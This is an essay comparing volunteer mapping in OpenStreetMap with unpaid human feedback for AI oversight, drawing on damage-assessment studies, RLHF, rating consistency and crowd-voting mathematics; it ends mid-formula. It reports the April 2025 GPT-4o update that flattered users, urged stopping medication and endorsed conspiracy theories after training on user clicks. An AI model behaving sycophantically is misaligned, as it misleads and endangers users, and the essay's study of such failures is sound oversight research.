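# What volunteer mapping communities reveal about unpaid human feedback for AI oversight

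## How volunteer mapping and AI feedback work, and the argument that links them

OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a free map database of the world that anyone with an account can edit. Steve Coast founded it in 2004, and volunteers have done most of the work since. In artificial intelligence (AI), human feedback means people's judgments of what an AI system produces, such as a vote for the better of two answers, a rating, a correction, or a report that something went wrong. Developers use these judgments to train and evaluate AI systems. They pay for most of the feedback used in training, but some researchers would have unpaid people provide part of it. Those people would then take on part of AI oversight, which means finding out whether a system behaves acceptably and correcting it when it does not.

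It is hard to tell from AI alone whether unpaid people can do that, because volunteer projects there are few and young. Mapping has a longer record. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008–2024)*, counted 1,926 academic publications on OSM up to June 2024. Researchers began by asking how volunteers produce the data and how good it is, and anyone planning volunteer oversight of AI has to answer the same questions.

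### Editing the map

OSM stores the world as points, lines and groups of these, and mappers describe each one with tags. A tag consists of a key and a value, both short texts. On a line, highway=residential marks a street where people live, and maxspeed=50 records a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. On a point, amenity=cafe marks a café. To edit the map, a person opens an area in a browser or phone app, draws or changes something, and uploads the result, called a changeset, with a brief comment. The changeset enters the database at once, and other mappers in the area may look it over afterwards. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Beginners' guide*, a newcomer needs no special equipment or experience, only some knowledge of the neighbourhood.

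OpenStreetMap has no fixed list of tags. Both halves of a tag are free text, and OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tags* reported over 100,000 distinct keys in May 2026. Mappers rely on convention to keep the data consistent. They discuss what a tag should mean and write the answer on the wiki, though they sometimes go on disagreeing about it. They are stricter about what may go on the map. A feature has to be current, lasting, fixed in place and verifiable by other mappers, and the beginners' guide explicitly rules out opinions, personal reviews and star ratings.

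More than ten million people had registered with OpenStreetMap (OSM) by mid-2025, but the OpenStreetMap Wiki lists only 2.25 million who had ever contributed. *New User Statistics in ohsomeNow*, from HeiGIT, a German institute that tracks OSM activity, gives a slightly later total of almost 2.4 million contributors, with around 50,000 active in each month of 2025.

Hobby mappers choose what to map, often the streets they walk every day, while humanitarian mappers work on areas that somebody else has chosen, usually from satellite images and often from another continent. Humanitarian mapping took off after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. According to Pioneers Post's *Mapping a fairer future*, the software engineer Mikel Maron assembled a team within 48 hours to trace roads and buildings from fresh imagery, and within a month hundreds of volunteers were adding to a map that the UN and Doctors Without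 Borders used in their response. The non-profit Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) grew out of that effort. HOT's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that 768,000 people have mapped with the organisation since 2010, 25,000 of them in 2025.

HOT's response to the March 2025 Myanmar earthquake shows how it divides labour. Over 3,300 remote volunteers added 1.7 million buildings in 29 townships. Identifying which buildings the earthquake had damaged was harder, so HOT gave that task to 16 experienced mappers who lived in Myanmar and could draw on local knowledge.

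Two tools organise this work. The Tasking Manager, which Missing Maps' *HOT Tasking Mananger* describes as a coordination tool for volunteers worldwide, splits an area into small squares so that many people can map it at once and more experienced mappers can check the result. In MapSwipe, an app for a quicker and simpler job, volunteers swipe through satellite image tiles and tap the ones that contain, say, a building. In the diary entry *Happy 10th birthday MapSwipe!*, the mapper bluestarfish (2026) recalls that humanitarian mappers wanted the app because they kept opening tasks with almost nothing to map. In ten years, 136,000 people have made 216 million swipes. MapSwipe shows each set of images to at least three people and records what share of them gave each answer.

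Companies also pay staff to edit the same OSM database as volunteers. HeiGIT gives the example of a team at Meta that works mainly on roads in larger American cities. Findings about OSM are therefore not always about volunteers.

### What developers do with human feedback

The best-known way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. Then they collect preference votes, in which a person sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. They use these votes to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would approve of an answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm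 adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A vote records only which answer won, so the reward model has to work back from wins to scores. The common assumption here is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend on nothing but the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted chances best fit the recorded votes. The basic formula has no term for the voter, so a careful vote counts the same as a careless one or one from somebody who simply liked the tone. Some interfaces ask how strongly the voter prefers one answer, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced this to a win or loss before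 training. The reward model then scores large numbers of answers that no person has seen, so a habitual mistake among the voters can affect many of those scores.

Ordinary users supply feedback too. A chatbot may put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under its answer, or offer two answers and ask which is better. Depending on the product, developers may train on these clicks or only use them to compare models. Lambert writes that AI-generated feedback, which is far cheaper than human feedback, has taken over or extended many parts of the process, while automatic checks can mark answers in fields such as mathematics.

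Outside training, votes are also used to rank AI systems. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It ranks models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models at a time.

A league table is of limited use for finding out what a model does wrong. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports from the people a system affects. Its leading example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained online that the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not spotted the problem beforehand, and withdrew the update within about a week. Enough people posted about the fault for the company to notice, but it was also widespread and easy to turn into a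 funny or alarming post. Dai and colleagues worry about faults that affect few users and would never spread that way.

Dai and colleagues propose a remedy in which affected people report specific experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects already works this way. An unusual number of similar reports prompts an investigation, although a single report proves little. Dai and colleagues know of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

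### Paid and unpaid, crowd and community

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. According to Lambert, a developer signs a contract with a vendor, agrees on detailed instructions and receives the data in weekly batches; a smaller, six-week contract costs about $500,000. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 annotators in five countries worked on *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset, and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. They also went through training, during which they could ask questions. A volunteer project can offer training too, but it can't withhold pay from people who ignore the training.

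"Unpaid" covers several situations. OpenAssistant, a project that the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, drew over 13,000 volunteers who set out to create open training data. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down in ChatGPT is also unpaid, but came for an answer and gives feedback incidentally. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to assess the quality of legal work, some lawyers took part through their firms' pro bono programmes without extra pay, while others typically earned $100 to $150 an hour for the same kind of task. Evidence from mapping applies best to the OpenAssistant volunteers and rather poorly to ChatGPT users, who, unlike mappers, didn't set out to contribute.

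Projects also differ in how their contributors are connected. In a crowd, strangers answer separately and somebody else adds up the answers. A community has shared rules, ways for members to reach each other, and a record of who did what. MapSwipe's tallies and Arena's votes are close to the work of a crowd. OSM is mostly a community. It keeps a full editing history for each user, and, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Welcome to Wikipedia users*, mappers talk through messages, comments on changesets, forums and sometimes local meetings.

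OSM deliberately moved further in this direction. It has not allowed anonymous edits since April 2009. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Anonymous edits* explains that nobody could write to an anonymous user who kept making mistakes, and that those mistakes sometimes overwrote other people's work. In *anonymous editing*, Kozuch (2011) asked on the project's help site whether such edits might return, and one person replied that OSM is "not mainly about data, but about the community of human beings" who maintain it.

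The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a similar distinction for natural resources. A pasture that anyone can use without rules is prone to overgrazing. Ostrom found many pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries because a defined group governed them. Members could help change the rules, monitors answered to the members, and penalties for breaking a rule started small. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the idea to AI, including the data and benchmarks used for evaluation. Copying a dataset takes nothing away from anyone, but the labour of curating and documenting it can be exhausted. The same should be true of a pool of volunteer feedback, which depends on the limited time of the people who maintain it. However, the paper's framework classifies institutions and does not establish whether a governed community gives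 better feedback on AI than a crowd does.

### The argument for unpaid feedback

Proposals for volunteer feedback tend to take a good deal for granted. Written out, the assumptions make an argument with eight premises:

1. Volunteers judge accurately.
2. More volunteers mean fewer errors.
3. Volunteers can check one another.
4. People can check what machines produce.
5. Volunteers' attention reaches what matters.
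6. Contributors can speak for the people whom the system affects.
7. The supply of volunteers lasts without pay.
8. The project can contain sabotage.

Therefore unpaid feedback can carry part of AI oversight.

No single author states the argument in quite this form, but its parts are easy to find in both fields. The OpenStreetMap Wiki offers a version of the third premise when it says that if one person enters bad data, the other 99.9% can check and fix it, though they may not do so. The fourth premise is becoming true of everyday mapping. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* reports that software increasingly draws the features and people validate them.

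The conclusion covers only part of oversight, so a premise that fails for one task may still hold for another. Some failures would still do more damage than others. If volunteers cannot see a fault, adding more of them or having them check each other will not reveal it. If they lose interest after a year, their earlier judgments remain good, but an AI system that stays in use needs monitoring for longer.

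Representing the people affected is different from judging accurately. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment can play. It can extend the designers' own judgment to cases they never get to, provide independent evidence about some fact, or carry authority, so that it counts because of who gives it. Most of the eight premises treat volunteers as a source of evidence, and the mapping record can test those premises fairly directly. The record is less useful for testing claims about authority, because whether a mapper has placed a river correctly doesn't depend on having a mandate from the people who live there.

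Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that crowdsourcing and citizen science could "democratize" the collection of data for aligning AI models, which means making them more helpful and less harmful. They also warn that such projects attract researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries. *Playing the Data* proposes training and fine-tuning AI models with the kind of feedback collected by two citizen-science games, Borderlands Science and Project Discovery, in which millions of players have annotated biological data.

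AI companies have also tried public input. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, participants suggested principles for a model and voted on them. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. OpenAI funded similar experiments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers both, concludes that such efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted".

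It is still unclear how volunteers compare with paid raters. Lambert's textbook lists this among the open questions about preference data, along with whether judgments that people make in a professional setting carry over to the users of the finished model. There also seems to be no published study that directly compares volunteer mapping with AI feedback, so any lessons from OSM about AI feedback have to be inferred. The two fields do overlap in places. For example, a comment under bluestarfish's diary entry mentions that MapSwipe data now helps to train AI vision.

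OSM bans opinions and asks mappers to record things that a second person can go and look at, which suggests that inference is safest for feedback that someone else can check. A reviewer can check a report that a chatbot told someone to stop taking their medication by reading the conversation. A vote for the more pleasing of two answers is much closer to the star ratings that OSM keeps off the map.

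## Accuracy: what volunteers judge well and what they cannot see

Accuracy is how closely a record matches the truth. To measure it, researchers need reference data from a better, independent source, such as an official map or a visit to the place. Without it, they often measure agreement instead, by checking whether several people gave the same answer. However, people who share a mistaken belief will also agree.

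*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that people who redesign websites for a living were asked to predict which design in each of 50 pairs had won an A/B test, a trial in which some users get one version and some the other. They were right 48.5% of the time, which is about chance. Yet they largely agreed with one another, and a majority vote among 15 of them picked only 24 of the 50 winners.

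Researchers often express agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two sources agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match. The practitioners' kappa was 0.53 with each other and −0.03 with the real results.

Usefulness is a separate matter because it depends on what the data is for. If a road is drawn six metres out of place, an ambulance crew can still use the map to find the right street, but neighbours can't use it to settle a dispute over a garden fence.

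### Roads and buildings

*How Good is Volunteered Geographical Information?* (Haklay, 2010) was one of the first studies to compare OSM systematically with an official map. It used data from the Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, and concentrated on London and the rest of England, where OSM had been running longest. On average, OSM placed features within about six metres of the Ordnance Survey's position. For motorways, the two maps overlapped by about 80%.

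The overlap figure depends on how wide a margin the researcher allows, and a narrower one would have produced a lower figure. According to Heidelberg University's *Exercise 03*, which has students repeat the test, Haklay used OSM data from March 2008. He drew a 20-metre buffer around the Ordnance Survey's motorways and a one-metre buffer around OSM's, then measured how much of the OSM buffer lay inside the Ordnance Survey buffer.

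Some of the mismatch may also be the Ordnance Survey's doing. Haklay used its Meridian dataset, which simplifies the shapes of roads. A blog post that overlays the two maps, *Accuracy vs Completeness*, points out that Meridian shrinks a square in Mayfair to a single point. In a place like that, OSM could differ from the reference data by being more accurate. (OSM had also covered only about 29% of England by then, but missing areas are a question of completeness.)

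Mappers have since added much descriptive detail. *Quality of crowdsourced geospatial building information* (Biljecki, Chow and Lee, 2023) assessed what OSM records about more than 500 million buildings worldwide. Contributors most often fill in the number of floors and the type of building, which a person standing in the street can usually see. These entries are very accurate in most cases, although overall quality varies enormously from place to place.

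### Typhoon Haiyan

Damage is harder to judge. Typhoon Haiyan reached the central Philippines on 8 November 2013 and damaged over 1.1 million houses, by official estimates. Aid agencies needed to know where the damage was worst, so the American Red Cross asked HOT's volunteers to use satellite images to tag buildings in OSM as damaged or destroyed. A building without a damage tag counted as undamaged.

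REACH, a joint initiative of two aid organisations and the UN's satellite analysis programme, then worked with the American Red Cross to check the tags on the ground. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) reports the results. Field teams visited 1,340 buildings in six municipalities. Five were among the places that volunteers had assessed most often, and the sixth, Carles, served as a control. The teams were local university students trained on a four-level damage scale. Their maps showed which buildings to visit but left out the volunteers' tags, so that the tags could not influence the students.

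The volunteers had tagged 36% of the buildings correctly. They did worse in urban areas, at 26%, than in rural and semi-rural ones, at around 40%. The totals for each category were also well off:

| Condition of the building | Volunteers' tags | Field visits |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 32.8% | 14.0% |
| Major damage | 29.2% | 39.2% |
| No damage or partial damage | 38.1% | 46.8% |

Volunteers over-reported destroyed buildings by 134%. Only 16% of the buildings they tagged as destroyed really were, and 15% had no damage. But half of the buildings they left as undamaged had major damage or had been destroyed.

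These totals allow a harsher reading than the report's. Randomly shuffling the volunteers' tags among the buildings would still have left about 34% matching the field visits. An accuracy of 36% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.03, hardly better than chance.

According to the report, volunteers generally under-reported damage, except in Tacloban City, which produced most of the surplus of "destroyed" tags. The pooled figures don't show this under-reporting, since volunteers put 62% of buildings in the two worst categories and field teams put 53% there. Tacloban supplied 342 of the 1,340 buildings, enough to pull the totals upwards.

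REACH tentatively attributes the Tacloban result to a "media effect". The city dominated news coverage of the typhoon, so volunteers may have expected ruins there and tagged unclear buildings accordingly. In Carles, which they assessed only after the researchers asked them to, they did not overestimate the damage to any building, though their accuracy was still only 39%. But Carles also differed because volunteers had already made and checked a map of its buildings as they stood before the storm. The coarse images may also explain the errors, since a habitable house with a badly damaged roof can look destroyed in them. The study cannot separate these causes.

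The field visits also had weaknesses. The students had no particular background in construction. REACH's scale had four levels and OSM's had three, so the researchers merged "no damage" with "partial damage" to compare them. Volunteers had assessed the damage seven to ten days after the typhoon, but fieldwork began after 20 days. Some owners will have made repairs in between, which could explain part of the volunteers' apparent exaggeration, but not the damage they missed.

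To find out why volunteers had missed damage, the researchers re-examined the images of a small sample of buildings, 25 in the larger of two rounds. Volunteers had left all of these as undamaged, while the field teams had found major damage or worse. Usually the building looked intact in the image, or the image was too blurred to tell. The researchers blamed the contributor for 20% of the tags they reviewed. They did not review the "destroyed" tags in the same way, so the sample provides little evidence about Tacloban.

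### The reply from the mapping community

When the researchers published interim results in February 2014, Pierre Béland objected on HOT's mailing list that the results made the OSM community look responsible for the limits of the imagery. He wrote that the aim had been to give early warning of badly hit zones, not to grade individual houses, and asked whether professionals would have scored much better with the same imagery. In the same thread, Sambale (2014, *Interim Report*) wondered how the volunteers compared with the UN's satellite experts.

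Béland's point about zones is fair in principle. Tags that are wrong about individual houses can still show which district is worst off, provided the errors are similar everywhere. The study did not test the tags for this purpose. But if the volunteers exaggerated damage mainly in Tacloban, their map would have made the most famous place look worse relative to the others, which could misdirect aid.

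The evidence on professionals favours Béland. IMPACT Initiatives cites a study of the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which an international network of scientists remotely assessed buildings and also reached 36% accuracy. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, engineers compared remote assessments with field observations and found a kappa of 0.22 for satellite images and 0.31 for sharper aerial ones. The matching 36% is a coincidence, since the disasters and damage scales differed, but experts clearly struggled with the same task.

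### Better pictures

Groß, Herfort and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring MapSwipe as a Crowdsourcing Tool for (Rapid) Damage Assessment*, gave volunteers much better images. Their test covered part of Les Cayes, a city hit by the 2021 Haiti earthquake. MapSwipe showed volunteers each 40-metre square before and after the earthquake, using a drone picture for the second view. At least seven people judged each of the 1,806 squares. The researchers then mapped the whole area again themselves as reference data, with two people working through every square. When the two disagreed, they discussed the square and looked at the drone picture in full resolution, which was sharper than the app could show.

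They scored the volunteers with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of squares marked as damaged that really were) with sensitivity (the share of damaged squares that volunteers found):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The volunteers scored 0.63 at best when reporting damage. MapSwipe volunteers score 0.90 or more when they only have to spot buildings. Plain accuracy was higher, at up to 83%, but it overstates how well the volunteers detected damage, because most squares contained none and a volunteer could get those right by never reporting any.

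Groß and colleagues also compared the volunteers with the European Union's Copernicus emergency service, whose analysts worked from satellite images with pixels about 50 centimetres wide. Kappa never rose above 0.16. At the threshold with the best F1 score, volunteers reported damage in 586 squares where Copernicus had recorded none, and the reverse happened in only 34. Groß and colleagues suspect that the professional data missed much of the damage. Drone images may well let amateurs see more than specialists can see in satellite images.

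*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels from drone and satellite images for 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes, using the same damage scale for both. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and those from satellite images under-reported damage by at least 20% relative to those from drone images. Without inspections on the ground, the researchers could not tell which label was right. Both kinds of image are taken from above, and flood damage may not show in either. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, agencies in Louisiana relied on drone images instead of inspections, and mislabelled damage led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired.

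*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same research group, analyses such labels from 187 annotators, nearly all of them school students who volunteered in return for guest lectures and community-service hours. A committee changed 25% of the labels made from aircraft images and 37% of those made from satellite images, which were half as sharp. The committee had no ground inspections either, so these percentages measure how often more careful readers of the images disagreed with the annotators.

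Reference labels made from the same kind of imagery as the labels being checked can contain the same errors, which then go unnoticed. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (2023) describes a computer model that mapped tornado damage in Mississippi. The model's average precision was 0.96 when compared with labels that people had made from the post-disaster imagery. Its precision was 0.86 and its sensitivity 0.80 when compared with the American Red Cross's ground checks. The measures differ, so the gap isn't an exact loss of accuracy, but only the ground checks could reveal damage that the imagery didn't show.

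### When the evidence is on the screen

Across these studies, volunteers do well when the evidence they are given is enough to answer the question. They can see where a motorway runs or whether a square contains a building, but a satellite image doesn't show a wall that has collapsed under an intact roof. Neither expertise nor more people looking at the same image helps much then. Better evidence does help, whether from a sharper image or from someone at the site. HOT took this approach after the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, when it left the damage assessment to mappers who lived there.

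People who lack the evidence tend to answer anyway, or the system records an answer for them. HOT sensibly told its Haiyan volunteers to leave unclear buildings untouched, but an untouched building then counted as undamaged. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, analysts using *HASTE* (2026), an AI-assisted damage-mapping platform, instead marked about 3,000 of 72,000 buildings as unknown because clouds hid them.

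We can draw the same distinction between the questions an AI rater might face. Anyone can see whether a chatbot replied in the language the user asked for. A rater who reads a confidently worded paragraph about the dose of a medicine, without a reference book, is more like the Haiyan volunteers. This comparison is an inference from mapping to AI, and the relevant AI studies measure rather different things.

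### Votes without a settled preference

A preference vote can fail because the voter has no preference to record. Damage mapping can't fail this way, because a house is either standing or not, even if nobody can see it.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the data used for RLHF commonly includes answers that don't reflect genuine preferences. They start from survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question twice, some months apart. They had no opinion but replied anyway, and Converse's successors call such replies non-attitudes. Other people form an opinion on the spot, so their answer depends on the wording of the question or on whatever comes to mind. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is reworded or asked again a month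 later.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on two datasets of 0-to-100 ratings of AI conversations or prompts. They looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in the first dataset and 36% in the second. One annotator saw the same exchange of greetings, a "Hello" and a stock reply, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and the lowest to a similar request in different words.

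Inconsistency of this kind doesn't simply cancel out. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. That doesn't prove the remaining annotators right, because a field visit can't check a harmfulness rating as it can check a map. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

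Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to identical exchanges, and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference. That percentage applies only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, and it depends on the researchers' own reading of each case. They accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is plainly better, and that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. Defenders of current practice could add that developers already have statistical models that allow for unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these models treat the absence of a preference as a noisy preference, when such ratings should be left out.

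A simple precaution is to let people decline to choose. In a small test reported in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of answers alongside the relevant background text. They called 39 pairs equally good, and a forced choice would have recorded those ties as preferences. In the other 57 pairs, their choice matched an automated ranking by correctness 41 times (72%).

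### The GPT-4o update

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 raises a different problem, because many of the votes behind it were probably sincere. The updated GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It had some reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in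 check. The company did not estimate how much the clicks contributed.

Users' approval also helped the update pass its final review. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, largely because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

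In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users' feedback clicks may have recorded quite accurately what they enjoyed reading, but users could not know when they clicked whether the advice would do them any good a month later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and more clicks from them would only have measured the same momentary approval more precisely.

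### Answers that readers cannot check

Two recent studies suggest that people rely partly on presentation when they cannot easily verify an answer. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants reviewing annotations sentence by sentence agreed with a human annotator and an AI about equally often. Asked which annotator they preferred overall, 44% chose the AI and 23% the human, apparently because the AI's work was better presented. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise finds that fluent writing and citations sway people's evaluations and can mask factual errors, although its participants were a small, specialised group at one institution.

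People also seldom admit that they can't tell. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 lay people judged whether pieces of visual evidence for a court case were AI-generated. They could answer "unsure", but only 146 of 2,720 responses did. An "unsure" option is still worth having, but a project can't count on volunteers to choose it whenever they are unsure.

Specialists have trouble too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Volunteers who don't know the subject would probably catch fewer errors, though the study did not test any.

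### Wrong answer keys and automatic tests

One remedy is to give raters an answer key written by experts, but experts also make mistakes. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*, each with a definite answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong. The researchers consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. With these corrected, the model was right in every disputed case and scored 49 out of 50.

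Older physics tests have the same fault on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that a leading model had apparently failed on every attempt. Of 152 such cases in three tests based on public exercises, they blamed the model for four and attributed the rest to the question, the official answer or the automatic marking. One marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. A volunteer who trusted such a key would reject good answers, much as somebody who trusted Meridian would "correct" OSM's squares into points.

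*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends that overseers establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference, and then introduce a single known error to see whether a reviewer finds it. A volunteer project could mix a few such items into its normal work to learn which errors its contributors can see. REACH made a similar suggestion in 2014, proposing that new mappers classify images from past disasters before they start on a new one.

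Some AI outputs need much less human judgment because a computer can check them, for example by running code against tests or comparing a calculated number with the right one. Developers increasingly train on such automatic checks, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that preference votes may become less important as a result. They expect human judgment to stay central to safety training and evaluation, where it is often unclear what a test should look for. Automatic checks also have gaps, even in *TheoPhysEval*, where two of the 50 problems left a convention unspecified and the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

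Volunteers are better placed to report faults that no test covered, and would add little by repeating tests that a computer can easily run. For example, someone who ran an AI-written program and watched it delete the wrong folder has seen the fault happen, while a rater who only read the code might have voted for the program.

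## Numbers: when more contributors mean fewer errors

Programmers who share their code have long relied on having many contributors to catch errors. In *Release Early, Release Often*, part of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The longer version is that with enough testers and developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Torvalds objected that these are often two different people, and that finding the problem is the harder part.

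Raymond's explanation depends on variety. More users use a program in more ways, and each brings different tools and habits, so a given bug is more likely to be easy for one of them. A thousand people who use the program the same way would add much less.

The law also requires only one person to notice a fault. Suppose one user in a hundred would spot a certain fault. Among 500 users, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. But if the same 500 people voted on whether the program worked, nearly all would say yes. Foody, See and colleagues (2015), in *Accurate Attribute Mapping from Volunteered Geographic Information*, point out that in mapping, too, a lone volunteer with the right answer is normally outvoted when the majority decides.

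People apply Linus's law to both OSM and MapSwipe. In OSM, mappers edit the same area in turn, and anyone who notices an error can correct it. In MapSwipe, several people answer the same question separately, and a rule combines their answers.

### Editing the same area in turn

In 2010, Haklay and three colleagues tested Linus's law on English roads by comparing their positions in OpenStreetMap with official data. Areas with more contributors had smaller errors, and OpenStreetMap's blog announced that the law applied to the map. However, accuracy improved little beyond about 15 contributors. Goodchild and Li, in *Assuring the Quality of Volunteered Geographic Information*, put the limit at 13.

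The study compared different places, so it can't show what would happen if more people started mapping one of them. Places with many mappers may also have had better satellite images or more skilled mappers.

In 2024, researchers reproduced the levelling-off in a computer simulation. They placed between 1 and 33 simulated mappers on a 20-by-20 grid of features, each of which could be up to 40 metres out of position. The mappers moved around and tried, with varying skill, to correct the errors they found. A feature 40 metres out attracted about 50 times as much attention as one six metres out. The resulting curve closely matched the English data, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The researchers attribute the levelling-off to people fixing obvious errors but overlooking subtle ones.

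That is plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. The researchers chose some of the settings to fit the English data, and switching off the preference for large errors made little difference to the curve. Even if mappers noticed every error, the model would still produce diminishing returns, because a mapper changes a feature only if the new position is better than the old one. If every attempt were equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 40 metres off, the average error would be 20 metres after one attempt, 10 metres after three and 4 metres after nine.

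Real edits can also make a map worse. Fonte, Antoniou and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing VGI Data Quality*, write that collaborative mapping improves data only up to a point, and that frequent changes to the same feature can reduce its quality. Goodchild and Li describe "tag wars", in which two mappers who disagree about what something is keep changing its tag back.

Other errors go uncorrected for years. Goodchild and Li describe a golf course in Goleta, California, on Wikimapia, another volunteer-written map. In 2009, someone with over 40,000 contributions labelled it as a different course about two kilometres away and described it as having rolling foothills and views of the Pacific, though it had neither. The label was still wrong when Goodchild and Li wrote their paper. A second, correct entry had appeared at the other course in late 2011, perhaps because they had been drawing attention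 to the mistake.

Goodchild and Li conclude that Linus's law works best for prominent facts. Goleta is fairly densely populated, but few people there may have had both the local knowledge and an interest in editing Wikimapia, which mostly rewarded new contributions. Although an enormous number of people could have corrected the entry, probably very few looked at it and knew it was wrong.

### Voting on one item

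Voting has simpler mathematics. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, each has the same chance p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which three or four people are right. If each person is right 70% of the time, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 84%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. Larger groups push the result further in the same direction:

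| Number of raters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 2% |

Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, and a majority of guessers does no better. People do worse than that only when something misleads them, such as a satellite image that shows an intact roof over a collapsed wall. This happened to some of the volunteers who assessed typhoon damage. If 101 people judge that image instead of five, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

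An average accuracy of 70% can hide such cases. If 80% of the questions are fairly easy and each rater gets them right 85% of the time, while the other 20% are misleading and each rater gets them right only 10% of the time, the average is still 70%. But the majority of five raters is now correct 78% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if every question were equally hard. Adding raters can't raise this above 80%, because a large enough crowd will answer the easy questions correctly and the misleading ones wrongly.

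### Errors in common

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If n raters' errors are all equally variable and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, then averaging their ratings reduces the random error as much as this number of independent raters would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

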